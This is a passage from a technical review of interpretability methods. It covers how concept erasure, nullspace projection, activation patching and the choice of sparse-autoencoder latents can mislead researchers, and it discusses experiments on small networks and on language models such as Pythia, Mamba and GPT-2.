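so a value of 1 means that the network is reduced to guessing. On parity and permutations, the small networks lost between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random subspaces of equal size cost at most 0.039. Two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 0.71 and 0.89 on parity after fine-tuning, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces.

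Some of this damage was inevitable, because the erased property was the label that the networks had learned to output, and Jiang mostly erased it at or near the last layer. A linear output layer can't recover a label that no linear probe can read. The experiment is therefore most convincing as a criticism of single-direction deletion, which had almost no effect even where the networks must have been using the property.

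The erasure was also incomplete in the pretrained models. Refitted probes still scored 0.54 and 0.64 on parity, where chance is 0.50, and only 4 of 16 runs across parity and brackets reached chance. Results varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity, so a single run could have been misleading.

After the feature was removed, one small Mamba network still solved parity as well as before, although a refitted probe scored only 0.514. This also happened at the last layer, where a linear probe should do about as well as a linear output layer. Perhaps the probe's weight penalty kept it from detecting a weak remaining copy of the feature, or the normalisation before the output layer made that copy easier for the output layer to use.

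### Choosing a layer when probes tie

Researchers often run an ablation at the layer with the best probe score, but when several layers tie, that choice is arbitrary. On the bracket task, every architecture that Jiang trained reached a probe accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. For the small Mamba network, choosing the best-scoring layer meant using the third layer for two seeds and the fourth for the other two. Deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.12–0.14 at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth. Averaging these results would make the difference look like variation between networks, when it came from the choice of layer.

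Jiang selects the earliest layer whose score is within 0.5 points of the best. This makes the choice reproducible, but it doesn't mean that the chosen layer matters most to the network. In the fine-tuned Mamba-130M, the bracket probe was most accurate (99.0%) in the last of the 24 layers, but deleting its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7%. Four layers earlier, the same kind of deletion reduced performance by 46%, with a standard deviation of 20 points over four seeds. It's therefore better to report the results for every layer than to name a single best one.

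### Matching the size of deletions

Comparisons between networks or feature sets also need a shared deletion budget. If nullspace projection runs until each probe reaches chance, it may delete 20 directions from one representation and 100 from another, and the larger deletion can do more damage whatever the directions contain. Jiang therefore also compares networks after the same number of deletions. For the transformer on brackets, the relative drops were:

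| Directions deleted, out of 128 | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Nearly all the damage from deleting 32 directions is specific to the erased property. Deleting 100 random directions, however, is enough to remove more than half of the network's margin over chance.

Deleting the same number of directions can remove very different amounts of variance. Many probes train on features rescaled to unit variance, and converting their weights back to the original scale gives more weight to features that barely vary. In the pretrained Mamba on parity, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one, so the 0.02% loss from deleting it is almost no evidence about whether the model uses that direction. Conversely, deleting a high-variance direction may cause damage simply because it changes the activations so much. To rule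 this out, Jiang also deleted random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. These deletions never caused a relative drop above 0.004.

The probe and the deletion must also act on the same activations. Mamba's software returns a block's output separately from the running total to which the network adds it. Probing one and altering the other tests different representations. In the last few layers, this mistake can make a large effect disappear.

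### Misleading directions

An intervention can even change the output through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output $y$:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The output ignores $h_1$. The second value, $h_2$, could affect the output but is always zero, so only $h_3$ carries the signal.

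Their intervention is activation patching, which replaces part of an input's activations with values from another input. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, we replace $h$ with $h + (v\cdot h^{*} - v\cdot h)\,v$, where $h^{*}$ comes from the other input. With $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ and another input $x'$, the hidden values become

$$\left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right),$$

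and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The network behaves as if $v$ carried the signal, although $v$ combines a value that the output ignores with one that is always zero.

Deletion is misleading in the same way. Deleting $v$ gives $(x/2,\; -x/2,\; x)$, and the output falls to zero for every input. A refitted probe would show that $x$ is still perfectly readable, but it wouldn't identify the direction the network uses, because deleting $h_3$ also reduces the output to zero and leaves $x$ readable from $h_1$.

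Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the language model GPT-2, using sentences that it should complete with whichever of two names has appeared only once. Patching along one direction in an intermediate layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but replacing all the layer's activations increased it by 8%. If patching part of a layer has a much larger effect than patching all of it, the intervention may have created a new pathway.

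They then removed the part of the direction that the next step of the computation ignores, and the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Values above 100% mean that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can also reject the right direction. In the small network, removing the ignored part leaves only 20% of the effect of $h_3$, but 40% of the effect of the misleading direction. If we rescale the remaining parts to length 1, both have the full effect, because the output depends on only one direction. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works, and the GPT-2 results are better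 evidence for the test.

Wu and colleagues question that evidence too. The patch along the intermediate-layer direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several parts of a network often share a task, so one part can matter without changing the final answer. The low rate makes the GPT-2 example less dramatic, but it doesn't explain why patching one direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer.

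### Choosing latents to remove

Researchers often choose which SAE latents to remove by how strongly they correlate with a property. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested such choices on four language models with one SAE each. They predicted the effect of setting a latent to zero from a linear probe's coefficient, and also from the gradient of the model's output. If $F(H)$ is the output for activations $H$ and $\Delta(H)$ is the change that the intervention makes, the gradient prediction is

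$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in only 17–35%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, which used only the last token and so predicted no change for latents active elsewhere. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. When probes used all positions, most of these no-change predictions disappeared, but the probes still greatly overestimated the effects.

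Guo and colleagues illustrate the gap with activations that store a variable twice, $H = (X,\; X)$, and an output that depends only on the second copy. A probe on the first copy predicts that changing it will change the output one for one, but the true effect is zero. More generally, they prove that activations and labels alone can't determine the effect of an intervention that moves activations in a direction along which they never vary in the data. This is because we could change how the network responds to that direction without changing its output on any observed input. The limit applies to any analysis of activations and labels, whether it measures accuracy or codelength.

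Gradients supply the missing information with one backward pass per input. On new prompts, deleting latents chosen by gradient had larger effects than deleting those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient, for every model and task. Gradients were less consistently better than a more elaborate importance score, which did better on one of the four models. Gradients accurately predict the effects of only small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed latents to five times their highest observed activation, the gradient-based predictions were usually far off.

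### Comparing whole models

Models with similar probe scores can behave very differently. In Liang and colleagues' study of engineering sketches, probes for relations between shapes scored 0.68–0.73 on eight language models. When the models had to name the relations themselves, they scored from 0.03 to 0.34. Brief fine-tuning on 400 examples substantially improved the three models that received it, so this range partly reflects how well each model handled the question format.

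After the input was corrupted, restoring the original activations at one layer often restored the probe's prediction. This is evidence about the probe, not about the model's answers. Moving activations from one class average towards another did not reliably produce the intended answer.

Two models usually differ in architecture, training and skill, so a difference between them after an ablation may have several causes. Jiang isolates one cause by training networks on the same bracket strings and changing only what they had to predict. Some learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and others the nesting depth. At the transformer's third layer, a probe for bracket type scored 0.96 on the first group and 0.54 on the second (chance is 0.50). When the depth target had only two classes, the probe still scored just 0.56, so the number of classes didn't explain the gap.

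Differences in how well models have learned a task can look like differences between architectures. In a first test of larger models, at 1.4 billion parameters, the bracket-type probe was near chance on a Pythia model and scored 0.81 on a Mamba model, but the two models had not learned the task equally well. When Jiang compared them at similar task accuracy, all the probes scored between 0.84 and 0.87.

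### Nonlinear copies

Nullspace projection, mean projection and LEACE all remove only what a linear probe can detect. If the property is whether $s$ and $t$ agree, a logistic regression on $(s,\; t)$ finds no useful weights. Nullspace projection would therefore delete nothing, although a network with one nonlinear layer could compute the property perfectly. If erasure in an early layer does not reduce the model's performance, later layers may have rebuilt the property from a nonlinear copy.

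Removing such copies is still an open problem. Jiang cites a 2022 attempt by Ravfogel and colleagues to extend erasure to nonlinear probes, but it blocked only one kind of probe. Refitting a nonlinear probe after the deletion can reveal a remaining copy, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

The studies described here also don't fully compare SAEs with equal probe accuracy. Dokme and Vishwanath compared SAEs without refitting the probes. Jiang refitted the probes, but compared layers and models instead of SAEs. A full comparison of two SAEs with equal probe accuracy would need to delete the same number of similarly active latents from each, refit the probes after each deletion, and repeat the experiment over several training seeds.
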